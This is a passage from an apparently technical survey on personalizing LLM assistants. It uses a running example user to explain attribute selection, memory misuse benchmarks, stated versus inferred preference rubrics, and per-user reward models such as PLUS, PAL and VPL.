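Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if each judge kept the same proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose a person says yes to 20% of attributes and a model says yes to 50%. By chance, both would say yes in 10% of cases and no in 40%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.5. If they agree on 65% of cases, kappa is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.30.

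The average kappa was 0.43 between two annotators, 0.60 between two models and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A developer who checked one model's selections against another's could therefore overestimate how closely they match human judgment.

Over-selection explains much of the gap. In the example above, even a model that found every attribute the person had marked would agree with them on only 70% of cases, because it selects the attribute in another 30% where the person did not. Its kappa could not exceed 0.4.

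A developer can also measure a selector's errors directly by comparing its choices with the attributes that a majority of human raters marked relevant. Precision is the share of the selector's choices that the majority also marked relevant. Recall is the share of all the attributes the majority marked relevant that the selector chose. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

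| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human verdicts | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa, trained on human verdicts | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Memory systems commonly search for attributes that resemble the prompt in meaning. This method achieved an F1 of only 0.38, while selecting every attribute would score about 0.3.

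Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was the best selector after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the human majority. Before training, it treated the user attribute "is a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. After training, it treated the attribute as irrelevant because a basic definition would be the same for anyone.

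The trained model gained precision but lost some recall, so it misses about a third of the attributes that people consider relevant. RoBERTa's test set contained only five prompts, so its score could change considerably on others. Good selection may also not be enough. Even when the models received only attributes that the annotators had selected, people judged over half of the personalized answers no better than generic ones.

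### When the right answer is to ignore the profile

A preference can be true and similar to the request but still be wrong to use. For example, when someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, a similarity search finds the music preference. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* For each request and preference, a model decides whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer.

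When the preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models' prompt included a reminder to consider whether the preference applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people ignored all of them in 75% of cases, while GPT-5 never did.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures support this only weakly, because the smallest of the four models had the lowest score.

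Their repair makes the model reason about why the user chose those words. It lists the user's possible intentions and imagines how the user would have phrased a request for each. A person who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so the plain request for sleep audio counts against that reading. In symbols, for an intention *i*, a request *q* and a memory *m*:

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m)$$

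The method ranks the possible intentions behind a request by how likely the user would be to write the request if they had that intention, and separately by how plausible the intention is given the user's profile. It then picks the intention with the best combined rank. When memory held several preferences, the method handled all of them correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative prompt. It also fixed about 80% of the failures that the researchers collected from a commercial assistant.

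*OP-Bench* (2026) tested complete memory systems for irrelevant use of memory, repetition and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered scores by 26–61% relative to the same model without it. With GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 83.1 to 56.0 with simple retrieval and to 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarizes memories. Some drop was inevitable, because a model with no memory can hardly overuse it. MemU may have scored lower than simple retrieval because summarizing a user into a few general traits makes those traits seem to apply everywhere.

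### How a wrong attribute reaches the reward

Suppose Ruta pastes in a notice about a laboratory visit and writes, "Rewrite this for parents who know no chemistry. Keep it very simple." The extraction model records "prefers very simple explanations of science" with a confidence of 0.7. The attribute describes what the parents need, but it goes into her profile because its confidence is above the 0.4 cut-off.

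In November, Ruta asks whether to take vitamin D. The selector picks the false attribute, as a careful human might, because it would be relevant if it were true. Selecting for relevance therefore cannot catch this kind of error. The verifier was more likely to catch it, since its input would have included both the attribute and Ruta's original request.

The judge now has to choose between "Yes, take it daily." and a paragraph on how mixed the evidence is. Suppose its choice earns a reward of 1 and the other answer 0. The policy that maximizes the training objective from the first section, reward minus a penalty for drifting, multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 0.5, the result is:

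| | Without the false attribute | With the false attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "Yes, take it daily." | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for the careful paragraph | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of the short answer after training | 12% | 88% |

A single request on behalf of other people has reversed the reward. The training curve would not show the problem, because the assistant's average reward rises just as much whether or not the reward is reversed.

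The false attribute can also do more damage than Ruta's mistaken choice about the letter. That mistake is one comparison out of seven, while the attribute could affect the verdict on every scientific question she asks. If the assistant stops offering her careful answers, she can no longer correct the profile by choosing one.

### Summaries trained to predict choices

A profile can be accurate without helping a judge predict the user's choices. For example, Ruta teaches chemistry in Kaunas, but that gives little indication of which answer she would choose. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe PLUS, a method that trains a language model to write summaries that help predict choices.

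PLUS has two parts. A summarizer reads the user's past conversations and writes a short text *z*, and a reward model scores answers with *z* in its prompt. If the user chose answer *A* over answer *B*, both parts learn from the same loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(A \mid z) - r(B \mid z)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the summary added. The reward model learns from it in the usual way. The summarizer is trained with reinforcement learning, using −*L* as the reward, because a summary's usefulness can only be measured once it is complete.

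For Ruta's question about magnesium, a summary such as "asks about sleep and health" might leave the two answers' scores only 0.1 apart. The model then gives her actual choice a probability of 0.52, and the summarizer's reward is −0.64. The summary "wants to know when evidence is mixed" might widen the gap to 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.82 and the reward to −0.20. Training makes summaries like the second more likely. The summarizer and the model take turns learning while the other is held fixed, so each adapts to the other's latest version.

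Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on artificial users, each of whom valued certain qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, and on PRISM. These are the accuracies with a reward model of half a billion parameters:

| | Artificial users, two types | Artificial users, four qualities | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Past examples in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
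| Summaries by an untrained summarizer | 59.9% | 56.9% | – |
| PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| True preferences in the prompt | 69.1% | 70.6% | – |

With two types of artificial user, PLUS did as well as a reward model that received the true preferences. GPT-4o's summaries reached only 59.3% on the same test, even with a larger reward model, so the training seems to matter more than the summarizer's general ability.

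An experiment with cat and dog lovers suggests why. For a user who preferred to read about cats, one summary from an untrained summarizer described a taste for short, factual information, while the trained summarizer identified an interest in cats. Errors like the untrained summarizer's may also explain why SynthesizeMe's personas added so little to its examples, as described in the previous section.

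On PRISM, where the users are real, the gain over the global reward model is much smaller, at 3.1 points. That test used new conversations by participants whose other conversations were in the training data. PLUS and the other personalized reward models all performed poorly for participants absent from the training data.

PLUS can also summarize ordinary chats that contain no recorded choices. It still reached 68.3% this way on the two types of artificial users. This approach would suit people who never rate answers, although the developer still needs comparisons from other users to train the system.

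The summaries can also be used with other models. Nam and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o for 308 PRISM participants outside the training data, and its answers with the summaries beat its default answers 72% of the time. But the comparison used a reward model built on the participants' survey responses, so the figure does not show that the participants themselves would have preferred those answers.

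Like any simulated user fitted to recorded choices, PLUS can learn the wrong preferences from mistaken choices, such as Ruta's choice about the letter. But its summary is readable text, so she could correct it if the developer showed it to her.

### Preferences that never came up

A profile can contain only what the conversations reveal, and people reveal many preferences indirectly. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) created 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences. The users expressed these preferences in four ways, ranging from direct statements to remarks about their experiences spread over several sessions. Models followed the preferences less well when they were expressed more indirectly and when the history was longer. The models also had trouble extending a preference to a new domain, for example from eco-friendly cosmetics to cleaning products.

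The format of the test also affected the results. Models scored well when they had to pick the suitable answer out of four, but they scored much closer to chance when they had to decide whether a single answer was suitable. Guo and colleagues suspect that models pick the odd one out without identifying the preference. A judge that compares two answers may use similar shortcuts.

If the history contains no clue to a preference, the assistant can ask the user. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated user who had one to three hidden preferences and a question, such as where to eat in Mumbai. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one per turn, and succeeded if its answer satisfied every hidden preference. The benchmark also included personalized summaries and the game of 20 Questions. Success rates ranged from 32%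 to 98% across tasks and settings. With more hidden preferences, the assistant generally succeeded less often and conversations were longer.

The order of the questions affected how many it took to find out that the Mumbai visitor avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini started with general questions and needed three. Qwen2.5-7B started with questions about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and needed five.

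GPT-4o played both the user and the judge in this benchmark. Its simulated user answered every question truthfully and never lost patience, but a real user who only wants to know which kettle to buy might leave before a fifth question.

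## Preferences the user writes down and preferences inferred from behaviour

A developer can find out what Ruta wants by asking her or by watching what she does. Economists call the results stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarizes research showing that the two often differ, because people tend to state ideals or socially acceptable views, while their choices also reflect circumstances and trade-offs. Either can be the basis for a rubric, an explicit list of criteria that a judge uses to score answers.

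### Two rubrics for one user

Suppose Ruta writes in her custom instructions: "Keep it short. No lists. Tell me when I've made a mistake." *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) defines explicit preferences as ones that a system can use without further inference, but even Ruta's instructions require some. To turn them into yes-or-no criteria, a language model has to infer what "short" means. A limit of three sentences, for example, would be the model's guess about what Ruta wants.

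Another model could write a rubric from her seven comparisons. She usually chose the shorter answer and avoided lists, so both become criteria. Comparison 7, in which she hurriedly accepted a compliment on her letter, suggests she likes approval of her drafts. In comparison 3 she chose a longer answer about uncertain evidence, so the model adds a criterion for reporting mixed evidence and gives it twice the weight of brevity.

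The judge then calculates the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, m_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *m<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) is 1 if the answer *y* meets it and 0 if not. Both sums include only the criteria that apply to the question.

Ruta now asks whether an exam paper is ready to print and whether blue-light glasses improve sleep. Question 4 on the paper has a wrong unit, and the evidence on the glasses is mixed.

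| Criterion (weight) | Exam: "Yes, it is clear." | Exam: two sentences on the wrong unit | Glasses: "Yes, wear them daily." | Glasses: five sentences on the mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated: three sentences at most (1) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stated: no lists (1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stated: points out mistakes (1) | no | yes | – | – |
| **Stated score** | 67% | **100%** | **100%** | 50% |
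| Inferred: the shorter answer (1) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inferred: no lists (1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inferred: approves of her draft (1) | yes | no | – | – |
| Inferred: reports mixed evidence (2) | – | – | no | yes |
| **Inferred score** | **100%** | 33% | 50% | **75%** |

The rubrics disagree on both questions, and each is right on one. Ruta's written instructions favour the answer that identifies the wrong unit, while the inferred rubric reproduces the mistake she made with the letter. On the question about glasses, the inferred rubric is right because it includes her preference for hearing about mixed evidence, which she never thought to write down.

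Checking an answer against a good rubric seems to be the easier part. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of answers to 2,830 questions, with one answer meeting the asker's criteria and the other avoiding them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. Ordinary answers would be harder to tell apart, since they aren't written to meet or avoid particular criteria.

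### What people can and cannot state

A user can read a written preference, correct it and take responsibility for it. Such preferences also seem to last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 PRISM participants who had written a few sentences two years earlier about how an AI should behave. When they saw their old text, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted, although 47% edited it.

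The participants also found methods that use deliberate input more acceptable, rating them 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Deliberate input included ratings of answers as well as written preferences, so the result counts against silent inference but not against learning from choices. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people who saw inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories wanted to prevent some inferences, correct others, and restrict how others were used.

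When people write down their preferences, they leave things out or describe them too broadly. PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities in an AI's answers before they chatted with any models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared seven of these ratings with the scores that 1,396 of the participants later gave to answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average importance was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for being factual and informative, and 87 for good writing. A judge learns little about a user who rates every quality as highly important.

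The questionnaire also didn't ask participants about length, the feature that mattered most, or about lists and headings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, after adjusting for the model that wrote it and for other features of the text. Answers with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored another 1.9 points higher.

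Chen and colleagues also found that broad qualities are hard to convert into criteria. They represented each quality with a measurable text feature, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. On average, participants who considered a quality more important did not reward its feature more, but they did give higher scores to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. This suggests that their stated priorities reflected real preferences, which the chosen features largely failed to capture. A model that interprets "short" as three sentences could miss the user's meaning in the same way.

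Concrete requests were more informative. Chen and colleagues used software to find requests about length in the open feedback participants wrote after each conversation. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The software missed most indirect requests, so it probably found only a small part of the requests in the feedback.

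People may also struggle to improve their own instructions. He et al. (2025), cited in the PersonaJudge paper, found that people who repeatedly refined a labelling prompt did not reliably make the labels more accurate when they had no correct labels to check against. Ruta would be in the same position if she kept rewording her instructions without seeing the judge's verdicts. A developer could help by running the judge with each version on her past comparisons and showing her where it disagreed with her.

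### What behaviour adds and what it mixes in

People's choices can reveal tastes they never described. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), researchers trained a separate classifier on each reader's judgments of creative writing, then grouped the readers by the text features that best predicted those judgments. Most general readers fell into one group and most literary critics and experts into another, although the method used no information about expertise.

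A user's own writing can also supply criteria. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe PARL, a method in which a language model reads some of a user's past texts and proposes yes-or-no criteria. PARL then checks each criterion against those texts and keeps it only if a high enough share of them meet it. The required share can be as high as 100%.

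This check removes features that appear by chance in a single text, but a strict threshold also removes preferences that apply only sometimes. For example, "reports mixed evidence" would fail on Ruta's note about a school trip. "Uses complete sentences" would pass for nearly everyone, so it wouldn't distinguish her from other people.

PARL deals with such uninformative criteria through reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for rubrics that score the user's real text *y* above imitations *y*′ written by other personalization methods. The reward depends on this product:

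$$\Gamma = \prod_{y'} \sigma\big(\kappa\,(S(y) - S(y'))\big)$$

The constant κ sets how sharply the product responds to differences in score. Suppose κ is 10, Ruta's text scores 1.0, and two imitations score 0.8 and 1.0. The factors are 0.88 and 0.50, so the product is 0.44. If a better rubric lowers the second imitation's score to 0.8, the product rises to 0.78. Like PersRM-R1, the style-based judge described earlier, PARL assumes people want to read text like their own.

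Edits connect a user's writing more closely to the assistant's. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method by Shaikh et al. (2025) that tunes a language model to a user from a few demonstrations, such as the user's edits of generated text. If Ruta deletes the opening pleasantry from a drafted note to parents, the developer gets a rejected version, an accepted version and the exact place where they differ. Her comparisons never isolate the reason for her preference like that. But some edits, such as correcting a date, may have nothing to do with taste, and she has no reason to edit an answer about kettles that only she will read.

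Other behaviour is a weaker sign of preference. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants chatted with four models side by side. The model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their explicitly stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay gave the same favourite 72% of the time.

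An inferred preference also depends on the options the person had. PRISM's developers instructed the models to keep their answers under 50 words, and the median answer in the data that Chen and colleagues analysed was 57 words long. In that dataset, preferring longer answers may mean choosing 80 words over 30. In Ruta's record, the choice is mostly between a few sentences and a page. The same person could seem to prefer long answers in one dataset and short ones in the other.

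### Which source predicts the next choice

Chen and colleagues also tested stated and inferred preferences as predictors for the same people. They started with a global model based on features of the answers, and it ordered 65.8% of pairs in new conversations correctly. Then they added one source of personal information at a time.

| Added to the global model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
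|---|---|
| Importance ratings from the questionnaire | −0.23 |
| Similarity of the answer to the user's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Concrete feedback on the user's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Weights for text features, learned from the user's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Liking for particular models, learned from the user's other ratings | +0.13 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
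| No personal information, but a more flexible global model | +1.11 |

Neither the preferences users wrote down nor those inferred from their behaviour improved predictions much. Concrete feedback was the only personal source whose gain was distinguishable from zero, but Chen and colleagues did not correct for comparing 12 sources. The gain from concrete feedback was 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in 770, and improving the global model helped more than eight times as much.

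The participants had stable individual tastes, especially about length, but their histories were too short to measure those tastes, with a median of six conversations per person. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulated data in which people's tastes differed by the estimated amount gave correlations almost as low, so this result does not mean that the tastes were absent.

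Inference works much better with more choices on a narrower task. Chung and colleagues asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then had each choose between 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. Adding the survey answers to the choices did not reliably improve accuracy. But the survey asked about qualities such as rich characters and a gripping plot, which a 150-word passage can hardly show. The same answers might be more useful for predicting which book someone would finish.

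The PRISM result may also understate how much written preferences help a language model. Chen and colleagues' model could use a participant's wishes only by measuring how similar they were in meaning to an answer, whereas a language model can read "no lists" and check the answer for lists. In the small test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, o3 agreed with PRISM participants slightly more often when it had their own statements and ratings as well as an inferred persona.

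### Letting the user correct the inference

A developer can combine the two sources by inferring a rubric and letting the user correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with films and moral dilemmas. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films.
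2. The model compares options on each dimension, and the method uses these verdicts to find a matching direction in the vectors that represent the options.
3. After each choice, the user sees the inferences that the choice suggests on up to three dimensions, such as "love" for emotional depth.
4. The user affirms or removes each inference. In another version, the user can change its level on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love".

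About 450 people took part for each subject and made 20 choices each. Learning on the named dimensions alone raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random directions. These are the further changes when people reviewed the inferences:

| Kind of review | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

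The three positive changes were statistically significant and the negative one was not. Corrections helped most after only a few choices and less as choices accumulated. This pattern suits assistants because their users supply few comparisons.

Participants who could affirm or remove inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the resulting summary to one based on their choices alone, although their corrections had not made the model's predictions more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because participants saw summaries made with the experiment's original settings, while Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings tuned afterwards. Still, Ruta's approval of a rubric would be weak evidence that it predicts her choices.

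Assistant answers may also be harder to describe this way. Wojtowicz and colleagues derived 15 dimensions for them, including conciseness, structure and depth, but did not test these with users. The 15 dimensions captured 6% of the variation between answers, whereas ten dimensions captured about 15% for films and about 15% for dilemmas.

### When the statement and the choices conflict

Wojtowicz and colleagues' method needs a rule for choices that contradict a correction. For a single criterion with weight θ, it finds the value that minimizes

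$$-\sum_t \log\sigma(u_t\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}(\theta-\bar\theta)^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, where *u<sub>t</sub>* is the chosen option's score on the criterion minus the rejected option's. The second term keeps the weight small. The third pulls the weight towards θ̄, the value that the user's corrections imply, with strength μ.

Take the criterion "approves of her draft", which the model inferred from Ruta's hurried choice. She could remove it, which sets θ̄ to 0, or reverse it, which in this example sets θ̄ to −1. With *u<sub>t</sub>* = 1 for each hurried choice, λ = 0 and μ = 1, the model gives these probabilities that she prefers the approving answer:

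| Ruta's correction | After one hurried choice | After ten hurried choices |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the criterion | 60% | 84% |
| Reverses it | 40% | 78% |

She made the correction thoughtfully and the choices in a hurry, yet ten choices outweigh the correction either way. That would be reasonable if the reverse were true. Here, more data makes the prediction worse because every hurried choice errs in the same direction. A larger μ would protect her correction, but it would equally protect an instruction she had worded badly.

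A single μ for every criterion is therefore a poor rule. A developer could instead use inferred criteria only where the user has given no explicit correction or concrete instruction, such as "no lists". Ruta's rubric would then keep "reports mixed evidence" and drop "approves of her draft". Neither Wojtowicz and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested such a rule.

It would still leave the conflict between "three sentences at most" and the longer answer that Ruta chose about magnesium. The assistant could ask her, "Do you want a longer answer when the evidence is mixed?" She would probably say yes at once, although she had not thought of this exception when she wrote her instructions. But Ruta, unlike the simulated user in the benchmark by Tsaknakis and colleagues, could lose patience with questions. The assistant could save them for cases in which the stated and inferred rubrics pick different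 answers, because in other cases her reply would not change which answer she gets.

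## Reward models fitted to one user from a few comparisons

A per-user reward model can describe Ruta with a few numbers, where a persona or a rubric uses words. A developer fits those numbers to her recorded choices and the rest of the model to other people's choices.

### A score made of shared features and personal weights

The shared part of the model turns each answer into *K* numbers, its features φ<sub>1</sub> to φ<sub>K</sub>. The personal part is a list of *K* weights, one per feature, and the score is the weighted sum:

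$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, and each is either 1 or 0. If Ruta's weights are 0.8 for brevity and −0.3 for warmth, a short, cold answer scores 0.8, a short, warm one 0.5, and a long, warm one −0.3. In a real system, the features are outputs of a neural network and may not match anything a person could name.

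Developers learn the features together with the weights of many users. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights. If Ruta chose answer *A* over answer *B*, the Bradley-Terry model gives her choice this probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(w\cdot\phi(x,A) - w\cdot\phi(x,B)\big) = \sigma(w\cdot d), \qquad d = \phi(x,A)-\phi(x,B)$$

For *n* comparisons, the developer looks for the weights that minimize

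$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(w\cdot d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second pulls the weights, with strength λ, towards a starting value *w*<sub>0</sub>, which could be zero or the average of earlier users' weights. This term acts as a prior, an assumption the developer makes about the user before seeing any of her choices.

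In the first term, each comparison pushes the weights by an amount proportional to (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the user's choice. A choice with *p* = 0.2 pushes 16 times as hard as one with *p* = 0.95. This makes the fit sensitive to slips such as Ruta's approval of the letter with the wrong date. The more accurately the model predicts her judgments, the lower the probability it gives to such a slip, and the further the slip moves the weights.

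### What five choices leave open

Suppose Ruta makes five more choices like the one about speaking to parents, each time taking a short, cold answer over a long, warm one. The difference in features is (1, −1) in all five, so the model gives each choice the probability σ(*w*<sub>brevity</sub> − *w*<sub>warmth</sub>). Weights of (2, 0), (1, −1) and (0, −2) all have a difference of 2, so they predict her choices equally well. But (2, 0) describes someone who wants brevity and doesn't care about warmth, while (0, −2) describes someone who dislikes warmth and doesn't care about length.

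Now the assistant has a short, warm answer and a long, cold one. Their scores differ by *w*<sub>brevity</sub> + *w*<sub>warmth</sub>, and the five choices carry no information about this sum. Fitting therefore leaves the sum exactly where the prior put it. With λ = 1, three different priors give these results:

| Starting weights (brevity, warmth) | Fitted weights | Probability of each of the five choices | Probability that she prefers the short, warm answer |
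|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.82, −0.82) | 84% | 50% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (1.20, −0.20) | 80% | 73% |
| (−0.8, −0.2) | (0.20, −1.20) | 80% | 27% |

The last two models fit her record equally well but make opposite predictions about the new pair. More choices of the same kind would not help the developer choose between them. With fifty choices instead of five, the 84% in the first row would rise to 97%, but the 50% would not change. Ruta likes short answers, so the second row is probably closest to the truth, but the developer could only learn that from a different kind of comparison, such as one between these two answers.

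*n* comparisons can fix the weights in at most *n* directions. A model with 1,000 features fitted to seven comparisons would keep its prior in at least 993 directions. A developer can shrink the problem by using very few features, but then the model can express only the differences between people that those features capture.

Perfectly consistent choices cause a second problem when there is no prior (λ = 0). If the two weights differ by 1, the total loss on Ruta's five choices is 1.57. A difference of 5 lowers it to 0.034, and a difference of 10 to 0.0002. The loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite, and the model becomes certain of a preference after five choices. One contrary choice would prevent this, because five choices against one give a best-fitting difference of log 5, or about 1.6.

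Oversized weights would also distort the assistant's training. Under the drift penalty described in the first section, training can multiply the odds between two answers by *e* raised to the reward difference divided by β. With β = 0.5, the difference of 1.63 in the table's first row multiplies the odds by about 26. A difference of 10 multiplies them by almost 500 million, so the penalty would hardly restrain the assistant.

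### Weights over base rewards

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, uses the common form directly. Its features are base reward functions, each of which scores an answer, and a user's reward is a weighted combination of those scores. In a table of rewards with a row for every user and a column for every answer, each row is therefore a combination of the same *K* rows, one for each base reward, so the table has rank *K* or less. If tastes follow a few patterns, a handful of choices may be enough to estimate a new user's weights.

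*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which has the same structure and takes its factors from collaborative filtering, the technique shops and streaming services use to make recommendations. For comparisons, each row of the table is a user, each column is a pair of answers, and most cells are empty because most people never saw most pairs. The method fits a short vector to each user and each pair so that the product of the two vectors matches the filled cells, then uses the same products to predict the empty ones. If people who made the same choices as Ruta about titration and pensions also liked short, warm answers, her vector will resemble theirs, and the method will predict that she likes them too.

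That could answer the question her own five choices left open, but only by assuming that she resembles those people. The prior in the table above relies on a similar assumption when its starting weights are other users' averages.

### A mix of typical users

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mix of *K* prototypes, whose tastes the model learns from everyone's data. The weights are shares, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In one version, a function *g<sub>k</sub>* gives the ideal answer of prototype *k* to a question as a vector, and another function *f* turns the actual answer into a vector. The score measures how well the actual answer lines up with the user's mixture of ideals:

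$$r_u(x,y) = \Big\langle f(y),\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,g_k(x)\Big\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\big\langle f(y), g_k(x)\big\rangle$$

The right-hand side again has the common form, with each prototype's score as a feature. Suppose a short answer scores 2 points under one prototype and 0 under another, while a long answer scores 0 under the first and 1 under the second. For a user with 70% weight on the first prototype and 30% on the second, the short answer scores 1.4 and the long one 0.3.

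No share can exceed 1, so consistent choices cannot push these weights to infinity. The restriction also prevents PAL from representing anyone whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes. If Ruta wanted shorter answers than any prototype favours, the closest fit would be the prototype that favours brevity most.

Most of the evidence for PAL comes from artificial users. In one test, each user had a single interest, such as art or mathematics, and answered whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers fitted each new user's mix of prototypes to between 1 and 1,000 answers. With two prototypes, extra answers soon stopped helping, but models with more prototypes needed more answers per new user. In a separate simulation, a model with several prototypes could do worse than a model with one when each training user supplied too little data.

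Adding prototypes barely changed accuracy on real judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. For people in the training data, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. For new people it was 59.2%, 59.5% and 59.2%, but the figures for new people used average shares and none of their own choices, so they do not test fitting from a few comparisons. Chen, Rege and colleagues suggest that this dataset contains little individual taste. The annotators followed strict instructions, and the researchers who collected the data kept only annotators whose judgments matched the researchers' own often enough.

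### A code read from the choices

The methods so far solve a small fitting problem for each new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network to do this fitting in a single pass. In their method, VPL, an encoder reads a set *C* of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a list of numbers *z*, the latent code. A reward model then scores answers with *z* as an extra input. The reward model is a neural network, so the score need not be a simple weighted sum.

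Both parts learn from one loss, which they apply to another comparison by the same user, in which she chose *A* over *B*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over codes according to the probability the encoder assigns them. The second penalizes the distribution *q* for differing from a fixed prior *p*, so moving away from the prior lowers the total loss only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. PLUS, described earlier, uses a written summary where VPL uses a code.

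VPL worked well on users whom Poddar and colleagues had constructed. They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and defined users who always choose the answer with the higher score on one quality. They removed pairs on which all the users agreed. These are the accuracies with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

| | Global reward model | VPL |
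|---|---|---|
| Two users who agree on some pets and disagree on others, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two users, helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four users, one quality each | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The encoder received 1–4 choices in the test with pets and 2–8 in the other two. These users are easy to identify from so few choices. When two users disagree on every pair and never make mistakes, one choice is in principle enough to tell them apart. With four users the task is harder, and the gain falls from 25 points to 8.

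The choices also came from a fixed pool of comparisons, which contained 100 in the GPT-2 experiments. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey from which each user answers a few questions. Ruta's record instead consists of her own questions about kettles and pension letters, which no earlier user has answered.

VPL still beat the global model when random errors affected a quarter of the choices given to the encoder, and longer lists of choices made it more robust. When half the choices were wrong, and so carried no information, it did as well as the global model. Ruta made one error in seven choices, or 14%, but it was not random.

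Poddar and colleagues also ran into the problem of scale. Rewards for different codes came out at very different sizes, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. They replaced each raw score with the average probability that the answer would beat others in the dataset:

$$\tilde r(A,z) = \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[\sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big)\big]$$

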